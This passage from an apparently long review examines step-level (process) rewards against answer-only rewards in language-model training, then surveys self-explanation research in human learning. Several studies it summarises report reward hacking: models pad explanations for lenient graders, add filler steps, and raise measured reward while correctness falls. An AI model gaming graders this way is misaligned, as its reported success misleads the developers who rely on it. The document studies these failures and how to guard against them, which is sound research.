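The exact reward raised true quality from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Under the lenient sufficiency grader, true quality fell to 0.667 in one run, while the grader's score ended at 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations. In the two runs, the average number of features it named, out of ten, rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The recall grader, which also ignores superfluous features, led to padding too.

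The grader that checked only the decision failed in a different way. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so its attempts at a problem usually all earned the same reward. Group-relative training learns from differences in reward among attempts at the same problem, and 137 of the 150 steps had no such differences.

This study measures the quality of the reasons a model gives, so it can't show whether a good process reward makes the model's answers more or less accurate. The paper calls this quality faithfulness, but it is closer to soundness, because the study compares the reasons with the access rules, not with whatever the model relied on internally. The results show that training against step grades can improve reasoning a lot when the grades are right.

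They also show which kinds of error matter. A grader with one access rule missing gave scores that were much too low, yet true quality reached 0.875 and 0.840 because the grader still ranked explanations nearly correctly. A language model acting as the judge did little harm for the same reason, with a final quality of 0.865. Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the damage, meaning the quality lost compared with training on the exact reward, as

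damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which attempts earned different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for graders that tended to score too high and 0.77 for graders that tended to score too low. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the predicted damage is 0.18 for a generous grader and 0.08 for a harsh one. The likely reason is that a generous grader offers the model a bad habit to exploit, while a harsh one mostly withholds reward from good work.

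These constants shouldn't be used as forecasts. The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and numerical settings. The sufficiency grader did harm in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the harm ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and several planned tests failed to explain the difference. No model was larger than 4 billion parameters.

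### Better graders and hidden errors

If grading errors cause the damage, more accurate graders should produce better models. Wang and colleagues tested this with their *PRIME* benchmark. They trained two models with each of five graders, rewarding a solution only when its answer was right and the grader accepted its derivation.

| Grader | Accuracy on *PRIME* | Lucky guesses detected | Average score of trained 8B model | Average score of trained 14B model |
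|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.29% | 4.66% | 34.17% | 40.68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.23% | 22.14% | 34.40% | 42.20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.32% | 29.37% | 37.16% | 42.14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.74% | 36.83% | 41.26% | 44.82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.64% | 45.92% | 41.70% | 47.07% |

A straight line through the five points accounts for 93.7% of the variation in the smaller model's scores and 92.0% in the larger model's. For each additional point of grader accuracy, the smaller model scored about 1.0 point higher after training, and the larger model about 0.7 points higher.

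Part of this could be unrelated to reasoning, because better graders also judge final answers better. But in the same data, accuracy at judging final answers alone gives an R² of only 0.55 and 0.44. CompassVerifier judged answers better than either of the small Qwen graders, yet it detected hardly any lucky guesses and trained the weakest models. That fits the view that judging the derivation matters. Five graders are too few to settle the question, especially since they also differ in size and family and the researchers chose them to cover a range of ability.

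A grader that is accurate on a benchmark may not stay accurate once a model adapts to it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed what happens when training continues against a fixed grader that sometimes accepts bad responses. If p is the share of responses the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then the share of correct responses is p(1 − q), provided the grader never rejects a correct one. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.70 during training while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the measured reward improves by 20 percentage points, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 42%.

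Moya and colleagues also proved that no analysis of the training record can reliably reveal whether the grader is accepting wrong responses. A grader could give identical verdicts in two situations, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. The model would receive the same rewards and change in the same way, so the two records would look alike. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the grader, such as an expert's check on a sample of accepted responses. Moya and colleagues derived a correction to training that uses such checks. In a language model whose measured reward was rising while correctness fell, the correction made correctness rise again.

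Their theorem concerns graders that accept or reject whole responses, but the argument applies equally to a grader of steps. It also explains why Cheng and colleagues were helped so much by a few answer keys, which supplied information that the step grader didn't have.

### Filtering and gating

Some designs keep step scores out of the reward, or include them only when the answers provide no signal. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses them only to choose which solutions the model learns from. The model writes more solutions than training will use, and the method keeps a balanced number of right and wrong ones, choosing the right ones with the highest average step scores. If six of eight solutions are right and the method keeps four, it keeps the two highest-scoring right solutions and both wrong ones. Each solution's reward still depends only on its answer.

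A wrong solution can't earn a reward under this design, even if it is full of filler that the grader scores highly. Filler could still help one correct solution outscore another, so the method penalizes solutions that have only one step or too many.

The researchers compared their filter with answer-only training and with a reward that blended average step scores with the answer. The table shows average accuracy across five mathematics tests.

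| Starting model | Answer only | Blended reward | Filter on right solutions | Filter on right and wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending lowered accuracy for every model, and the solutions became long and repetitive. Filtering the correct solutions with the same step grader raised accuracy for every model. When the researchers replaced that grader with a much smaller one, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with filtering still scored 50.5–51.0%. Writing and grading surplus solutions takes extra computation, but filtering kept a lead of almost 2 points when they compared the methods at equal estimated compute, though they tuned each method to its best setting.

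The filter works, though it is far from precise. Using Claude as a judge, the researchers found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions before training. Discarding the half of the correct solutions with the lowest step scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, Claude flagged 6% of the correct solutions from the model trained with the filter, compared with 8% after answer-only training.

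*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores in training only when every attempt at a problem fails. A model trained only on final answers learns nothing from such problems. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model began training on MATH, 45.6% of the problems produced no right answers. In these cases, the method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, then compares that sum with the average for the group.

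Most of the protection comes from the gate, which lets the product of the step scores count only after a complete failure. Training the small model on that product without the gate or the answers gave 31.16% on grade-school arithmetic, compared with 71.11% for answer-only training. With the gate, the result was 71.00%.

The average gains over six tests were about 3.0 percentage points for the small model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports these as improvements of about 20% and 12%, which sound larger because they are averages of relative changes. A rise from 15.10% to 27.71% on one competition test, for example, counts as 84%.

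Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the summed scores for a problem by the same amount has no effect on training. This rules out some forms of hacking, but not adding filler to only some of the attempts. In the earlier table, the first of the ten filler steps would still have a sum of 9.0, compared with 2.9 for the real attempt with a mistake. The main protection probably comes from easier problems, where a model that habitually wrote filler would start to lose marks for wrong answers.

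To test for reward hacking, a second process reward model that wasn't used in training also scored the solutions. The model trained on products of step scores averaged 0.51 from the grader used in training but only 0.03 from the second one. The gated model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement carried over better. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so the difference in scores didn't come with a difference in accuracy.

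### When the reasoning is the product

In proof-writing, the user wants the argument itself, so rewarding sound reasoning also rewards the outcome, and the tax as defined here doesn't arise. But the developer also loses the answer key that corrected errors in other training methods, so the training depends entirely on the grader.

One solution is to write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. *Lean* is a widely used example. Its commands, called tactics, transform what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a reward with one part for the whole proof and another for each tactic. Lean shows which tactics are valid, and the method carries the first error forward to the tactics after it. Lean rejects a false step however clearly it is written. But it accepts valid steps that achieve nothing, such as swapping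 the two sides of an equation and then swapping them back, so the reward for completing the proof is still necessary.

A formal checker also tests only what someone has specified. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model with Dafny, a programming language whose checker tries to prove that a program meets its specification. If a specification says only that a program must return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The reward also gave partial credit to programs that built successfully but failed verification. Over a run with roughly 200,000 calls to the checker, the model quickly learned to earn more reward. The paper warns that the rising reward doesn't necessarily mean progress on the original tasks.

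Proofs in ordinary language need a trained grader, which becomes outdated as the proof-writing model changes. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues therefore retrained the grader in rounds. After each round, the improved model wrote new proofs, including some whose flaws the grader often missed. The grader reviewed each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it alleged were real. If these checks confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If they confirmed no flaws, it received full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

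Repeated checking helps because a single reading often misses a subtle flaw. If each reading has a 30% chance of finding it, eight independent readings have a 94% chance. But repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If a grader wrongly rejects a sound proof on 2% of readings, the proof has an 85% chance of passing eight readings but only a 27% chance of passing 64. Repetition also doesn't help with a flaw that the grader never detects. Shao and colleagues required 64 favourable readings before ending their search for a proof, and then had mathematicians mark the competition results, which provided an important check from outside the training loop.

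Later work has adopted similar safeguards. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a grader that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate readings. During training, another model rewarded this grader for how well its analysis agreed with an expert's, so guessing the right verdict wasn't enough. The grader scored 82.1 on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, well ahead of a strong general-purpose model.

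In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) showed that a small model can learn from this kind of grading. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then rewarded the model's own proofs with marks out of 7, which another model awarded using a marking scheme for each problem. The finished model scored 40% on a set of olympiad proof problems, and 57% when allowed up to 2 million tokens of reasoning per problem. These scores can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the imitation stage also contributed.

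Qu and colleagues used marking schemes that give partial credit for milestones rather than individual steps, such as 4 marks for proving that a sequence is bounded and 2 for proving that it eventually repeats. A model can't collect the same 4 marks twice by proving the result again, so it has less to gain from filler than it would if its score were the sum of step scores.

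## Whether answers depend on the reasoning that is rewarded

Even a perfect grader of steps can raise accuracy only if the model's answers depend on those steps. In the fraction problem, attempt B contained a false line that the model did not use to reach its answer. Removing that line would have made the solution sounder without making the answer more reliable. A reward for sound steps also has to improve on outcome training alone, which some researchers think already makes reasoning sounder.

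### Measuring the link between reasoning and answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tracked two properties of a model's reasoning during outcome training. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is how much the model's confidence in its answer depends on what it has written. To measure it, they cut off a chain of T tokens after the first k, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability it gives to its eventual answer. They then compare each p_k with p_T, the probability after the full chain, and take the average:

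CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 when they are equal to 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model gives the answer 14 a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything, and that probability never changes, the causal importance of its reasoning is 0. If the probability instead stays at 0.1 for the first five of six equal steps and reaches 0.9 after the last, cutting the reasoning after any of the first five steps gives a divergence of 0.53 from the final probability, and the average over all six cuts is 0.44.

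Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can work out the answer from the chain alone. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain and give the rest to a checking model twice, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the checker gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. "So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 6x − 14" would score 1, because the checker can finish the algebra without seeing the question. A chain that said only "Set up an equation and solve it" would score 0.

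Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound. Attempt D relies on a misread denominator, but its reasoning would still count as sufficient because a checker that followed its algebra would get 2/3 with or without the question.

### Outcome training on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 tasks, including sorting words, rotating grids of numbers and solving small sudoku puzzles, with a reward that depended only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. In an extreme case, another model's reasoning for a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

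To find out whether the reasoning was helping, Yu and colleagues trained the model again on each task with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the one that didn't. Where at least one measure had ended high, the model that wrote out its reasoning was about 18 points more accurate. Rewarding sounder steps would have little room to improve answers on the first group of tasks.

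Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a separate test on hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Most experiments on process rewards use mathematics, so they may overstate how much answers depend on reasoning in other subjects.

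The researchers then added either sufficiency or causal importance to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Three more runs with the causal-importance reward learned more slowly at first but matched outcome-only training by the end. The model could have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the score still improved when the researchers deleted every paraphrase of the question before scoring.

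With equal budgets, rewarding reasoning this way would probably reduce final performance slightly. The sufficiency reward requires calls to another model, which cost so much that the researchers couldn't repeat those runs. They also rewarded the model for relying on its reasoning and stating it clearly, so the result is weak evidence of how much rewarding valid steps would reduce performance.

Imitation had a larger effect on accuracy. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the model first learned to copy reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers, and then had ordinary outcome training. It ended at about 30% accuracy with no examples to copy and at roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of examples, where both measures were also much higher. But the examples also taught the model how to do the tasks. The added rewards didn't teach this, and accuracy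 didn't rise. This suggests that making a model rely on its reasoning improves its answers only if its reasoning also improves.

### The argument that outcome training is enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome training improves reasoning without a separate reward for it. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Let a be the chance of a right answer after a sound chain, b the chance after an unsound one, and p the share of chains that are sound. In group-relative training with large groups, the average scores are

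sound chains: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unsound chains: −p(a − b)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is greater than b, sound chains score above zero on average and unsound ones below, so training makes sound chains more common. For example, if p is 0.3, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the model gets 41% of its answers right. Sound chains then average +1.00 and unsound ones −0.43.

But these are averages, and each lucky guess in this example scores +1.20, the same as a sound solution with a right answer. Training also favours any bad habit that succeeds more often than the model's average on that problem. A habit that gives the right answer half the time would spread while accuracy is 41% and decline once accuracy passes 50%. Training does not select against a flaw that never affects the answer. Outcome training should therefore remove the flaws that reduce accuracy and leave many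 of the others, which developers have the least commercial reason to remove.

To test their argument, Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome training. When a problem counted as solved if any of K attempts had the right answer, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew. Some had taken this pattern as evidence that training adds no new reasoning ability. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also valid, the trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The 2025 questions appeared after the original model's training data was collected, so it couldn't have memorised them.

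The gain was less clear on two easier mathematics tests, and there was none on Minerva, a test with many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, so any single verdict is doubtful. But it judged each chain of reasoning several times, and the trained model scored well on AIME even when a chain counted only if every verdict was favourable.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the share of right answers with valid reasoning began to rise early in training. But late in training, when the model was answering nearly all the easier practice questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model and saw no improvement in the share of right answers with valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared their trained model only with its untrained version, so they didn't test whether a process reward would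 have improved the reasoning further.

### When answers and reasoning improve together

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when training graders. Their model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and judges whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that final judgement, not on the step labels. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first faulty step still rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

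The written thoughts were essential. In a related model, the score rose by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its thoughts and by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone. The researchers also derived a lower bound on how much the thoughts must reveal about which steps are valid:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L.

U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the model writes anything, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its final error rate, and L is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which steps were valid. If two verdicts are equally likely at the start, U is 1 bit. With a final error rate of 5%, E is 0.29 bits, and if L is 0.2 bits, the thoughts must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.2 = 0.51 bits about the steps. But if the model can guess the verdict with 95% accuracy before writing anything, U is only 0.29 bits, and the thoughts are no longer guaranteed to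 contain any information about the steps. This agrees with the results from the 40 tasks, where outcome training did little for reasoning that the model didn't need.

The effect also depended on the starting model. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, judgements of answers and of steps improved together and then levelled off. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lacked that preparation, judgements of answers improved quickly, but judgements of steps peaked early and then worsened. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without locating the error. Gains were also smaller on tasks where an AI agent uses tools, because the agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, which leaves no invalid step to find.

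Better step checking barely improved the choice of answers. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's step score by 25 points, but the share of problems on which it chose a right answer from eight candidates rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Choosing a right answer whenever one was available would have given 78.1%.

Outcome training can also make reasoning less reliable while accuracy improves. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), Jia, Zhang and Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. In one example, its reasoning arrived at X = −11, but it gave the correct answer, 10. The researchers also calculated a stricter accuracy, which excluded correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. During outcome training, ordinary accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, while the stricter accuracy peaked at 51.2% and then fell to 47.4%.

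They then tried adding a reward for the reasoning. One version used scores from a process reward model, and another had a language model rank the correct solutions to each problem. If four solutions are correct, with A best, B and C tied, and D worst, the ranking adds 0.5 to A's reward, subtracts 0.5 from D's, and leaves B's and C's unchanged. Wrong answers still get no reward, however well argued they are.

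| Training reward | Accuracy | Accuracy counting only supported answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer + process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Answer + separate score for each solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer + ranking of right solutions | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The tax was +4.5 points for the process reward model and −2.3 for the ranking, excluding the resources used to run the judge. The researchers think the process reward model failed because the trained model's solutions drifted away from those the process reward model had learned to grade. Such graders may also judge soundness poorly even without this drift. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that two of them scored lucky guesses about as highly as sound solutions.

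These findings differ from those of Wen and colleagues partly because the studies measured different things. A chain of reasoning can support its answer and still be invalid. The tasks may also matter, because a model rarely guesses the answer to an AIME problem but may often answer a question about a picture without using its written reasoning.

### Learning from meaningless reasoning

If a model can learn equally well from nonsensical reasoning, its accuracy may not depend on sound reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path and a record of how a standard search algorithm had found it. For other models, they replaced each record with one from an unrelated maze. They later gave the models outcome training. The table gives results on the kind of maze each model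 had trained on.

| Mazes | Search records | Correct paths | Valid records among these | Correct paths after outcome training | Valid records among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| With random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| With random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

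Models that learned from irrelevant records did better than those that learned from correct ones. The records still helped somehow, because a model trained on loop-free mazes without any records found only 10.0% of the paths. Outcome training raised accuracy in every case, but in one case it roughly halved the share of correct paths that had a valid record.

Researchers have found similar results with written reasoning. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which incorrect reasoning with correct answers made better training material than correct reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) taught a model to imitate long chains of thought. Training on chains with wrong answers made little difference, but the overall structure of the chains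 was critical.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a team that included two of the maze researchers, found the limits of this effect. The team trained models on invented arithmetic word problems of up to 15 operations, with solutions that a program can check. In some training sets, they scrambled the words in the opening part of each solution or replaced the solution with one from a different problem.

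| Reasoning in the training data | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The model did worse with reasoning from another problem than with none. Its average with that reasoning was still respectable because of short problems that it could solve without intermediate steps. On long problems, it did little better than always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time. The lightly scrambled solutions never passed the program's checks, but they kept most of the useful calculations. So the content of the reasoning mattered a great deal on long problems, even though the whole chain didn't have to be valid.

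The model trained only on valid solutions also sometimes reached right answers through invalid reasoning. This happened in 0.5% of its right answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 operations, well beyond its training. About half of those invalid solutions had no internal error, so a grader could detect the mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem.

All these experiments are mainly about imitation, not about rewards for what the model writes itself. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated the two stages. They corrupted the reasoning, the answers or both in worked solutions to grade-school problems, and had a 1-billion-parameter model imitate them. After imitation alone, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupt. After outcome training, it was about 60% in both cases. (They gave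 the model two attempts per problem.)

Outcome training without prior imitation reached only 35.0%. When the model first imitated eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the final result rose to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns the layout of a solution from imitation, and then learns to solve problems from the reward. The exact figures may be noisy, since eight examples with true sums led to only 60.9%.

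These experiments show that a model can recover from bad examples and that invalid reasoning can still help it reach right answers. But none of them compared a process reward with an outcome reward, so we don't know whether rewarding valid steps would have improved the model's performance further, especially on long problems, where relevant working mattered most.

### Gains under random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when right answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports the same contrast between Qwen and Llama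 in a replication.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Training algorithms limit how far each update can change the model, which may strengthen its existing habits, such as reasoning in code. The model may also have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Others think the starting model's strength matters more, since some models outside the Qwen family have also improved.

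Formatting may also account for some of the gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy rose slightly on a newer test, and that answers to the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that rewording the prompt can substantially shift the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models.

Comparing a process reward with an outcome reward on the same starting model removes part of this problem, because both versions get any benefit that training brings regardless of the reward. But adding step scores also changes how much rewards vary within a group, which could affect accuracy even if the scores were uninformative. A good control would shuffle the step scores among the solutions to each problem, which keeps their spread but removes their information. If the gain remains after shuffling, better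 reasoning didn't cause it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to show what a model could already do before training.

### A test to run before paying for step grades

A developer can run an inexpensive test of whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning. The model first answers a few hundred problems from the intended task, including some it gets wrong, with its usual reasoning. The developer then cuts each chain of reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately, and also runs the problems with no reasoning at all. If accuracy hardly changes, a process reward that makes the steps sounder is unlikely to improve the answers, and training a version to answer directly may work as well for less money.

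The next test is to alter a step that should affect the answer, as Nwadike and colleagues recommend, and let the model continue. In the fraction problem, changing "5x = 6x − 14" to "5x = 6x − 15" should change the answer from 14 to 15. If the model still answers 14 without comment, it probably isn't using that line. If it points out the mistake and corrects it, it is attending closely to its reasoning, so those cases need counting separately.

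Cutting a chain can make the reasoning look less important than it is. Suppose a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its chain and spends the rest checking it. Only the earliest cuts will change its answer. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the chain's causal importance would be 0.05. The developer should therefore look at where the answer is settled as well as the average.

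If the answers do depend on the reasoning, the developer should train a version of the model on outcomes alone and read a sample of its correct answers. Grading steps is most likely to be worthwhile if many of those answers come from methods that fail on other problems.

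## When explaining their reasoning helps people learn, and when it does not

People can also get right answers by following steps they don't understand. A pupil may apply a memorised method correctly to familiar problems and then fail when a problem changes slightly. Psychologists have studied self-explanation, or explaining new material to oneself, since the 1980s and found that it usually improves learning. But explaining takes time that learners could spend on something else, and they sometimes explain the wrong thing.

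### From physics examples to the circulation of the blood

The research began with *Self explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), a study of eight college students learning mechanics from a textbook. The students read three worked examples and explained whatever they understood as they went. Worked examples usually list actions, such as treating a certain knot as the body to analyse, without giving reasons for them. The students then solved the problems at the end of the chapter. The four who did best averaged 82% and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46% and 2.8 for the other four.

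A remark counted as an explanation only if it went beyond the text. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a further report on this experiment, describes how students who worked out what the examples left out gained general knowledge that completed their partial understanding of the principles. But the students chose how much to explain, and more able students may simply explain more, so the results can't show that explaining caused the success.

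*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) compared students who were prompted to explain what they read with students who weren't. Fourteen eighth-grade students read a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system and explained each sentence after reading it. The experimenter also asked them 22 times what a part of the system was for. Ten other students read the passage twice without prompts. Between tests taken before and after the reading, the prompted students' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the others' by 22. On the hardest questions, which required knowledge that the passage didn't state, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The prompted students had slightly higher scores on a standard achievement test, but they still gained more after the researchers adjusted for this.

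The researchers propose that explaining helps partly by filling gaps. The passage gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it covered. It described the septum, for example, as dividing the heart lengthwise, with the right side pumping blood to the lungs and the left side pumping it to the rest of the body. One student inferred that the septum was like a wall keeping the blood on the two sides from mixing. From this, a student could work out why a hole in the septum would make oxygen delivery less efficient, which was one of the test questions.

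Explaining may also repair a faulty mental model, which is a learner's picture of how the parts of a system work together. For example, many people falsely believe that the septum is porous and lets blood pass between the two sides of the heart. A student who believes this can read the sentence about the two sides without noticing a conflict, but trying to explain why the heart has two sides may reveal it. When Chi and colleagues reconstructed the students' mental models from what they said, every prompted student who had explained a lot had reached the correct model. Many of the unprompted students and those who had explained little had not.

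The researchers had intended the second reading to make study times roughly equal, but the prompted students took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. The prompted students gained about 15 points per hour, and the unprompted ones about 20. Another hour of rereading would not necessarily have helped more, because a third or fourth reading probably teaches less than the first. The questions about what each part was for also drew the prompted students' attention to matters that the test covered. The experiment therefore shows that the prompts and extra time together helped, but not how much of the benefit came from explaining.

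### Pooled results

To combine experiments that used different tests, researchers convert each result into an effect size. One common measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.55 puts the average learner in the higher-scoring group ahead of about 71% of the other group.

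*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) pooled 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants in all and found an average effect with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.65. The effect depended on what the comparison group did.

| Comparison group | Number of comparisons | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Same task with nothing added | 41 | 0.67 |
| Same task with explanations supplied | 6 | 0.35 |
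| Same task with another study technique | 7 | 0.30 |
| A mixture of these | 15 | 0.46 |

In 2010, Hausmann and VanLehn described a "coverage hypothesis", which holds that explaining helps only because it adds information that the lesson left out. If so, learners should do just as well when a teacher supplies the explanation. The effect of 0.35 in the second row suggests that producing an explanation has some additional benefit, although being given one seems to provide about half the total benefit. This estimate comes from six comparisons, and an earlier meta-analysis, also of six studies, found no difference between producing an explanation and being given one.

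The findings may conflict partly because some learners could explain better than others. In a 1988 experiment by Brown and Kane, preschool children who explained did better than children who heard an explanation. Only 2 of the 21 children in the explaining group failed to give a reasonable explanation, and both then failed to apply what they had learned to a new case. In experiments where self-explanation had no advantage over supplied explanations, learners typically struggled to draw the right inferences.

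The effect also varied with the type of prompt, averaging 0.87 for prompts that asked learners to define or elaborate a concept and 0.42 for prompts that asked them to justify a choice. Prompts about the learner's own planning or performance averaged 0.19, which isn't clearly different from zero. Learners answering these prompts may say little about the subject itself. Bisra also ran an experiment with 126 people who read short texts online, in which general prompts to explain led to better short answers than prompts about specific content or no prompts. General prompts may have worked better because they let learners explain whatever they found unclear.

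Study time is harder to assess, because for 47 of the 69 comparisons Bisra found no report of whether the groups' study times differed. In the 16 comparisons where the explaining group clearly took longer, the average effect was 0.72. In the five where the times were about equal, it was 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.65. That is still clearly above zero, and not significantly different from 0.72.

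Researchers who pooled only the mathematics experiments found smaller effects. The table groups these effects by what the test measured and when learners took it.

| Knowledge tested | Same day | One week to one month later |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a procedure | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting a procedure to new kinds of problem | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Explaining helped people most with adapting a procedure, which psychologists call transfer, and that benefit also lasted best. The other two delayed effects were far from statistically significant. Only nine experiments included a delayed test, so the figures in the last column are uncertain, but they give little reason to expect explaining to make ordinary knowledge last. Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) similarly concluded that self-explanation helped learners acquire knowledge of statistics but not retain it.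 Larsen, Butler and Roediger (2013) compared self-explanation with repeated testing in medical students. Six months later, both groups remembered more than students who had only studied, but testing had a much stronger effect. Adding self-explanation to testing made no reliable difference.

There is also little evidence from classrooms. Seven of the mathematics experiments took place in classrooms, and their average effects were 0.38 for procedures and 0.15 for concepts, neither statistically significant. Four of the seven used computer tutors, and the other three took place in colleges. It is therefore unclear whether a schoolteacher can get the same benefit by adding prompts to an ordinary lesson. A pupil working alone may write anything, because no experimenter is sitting nearby and expecting an answer, as in a laboratory.

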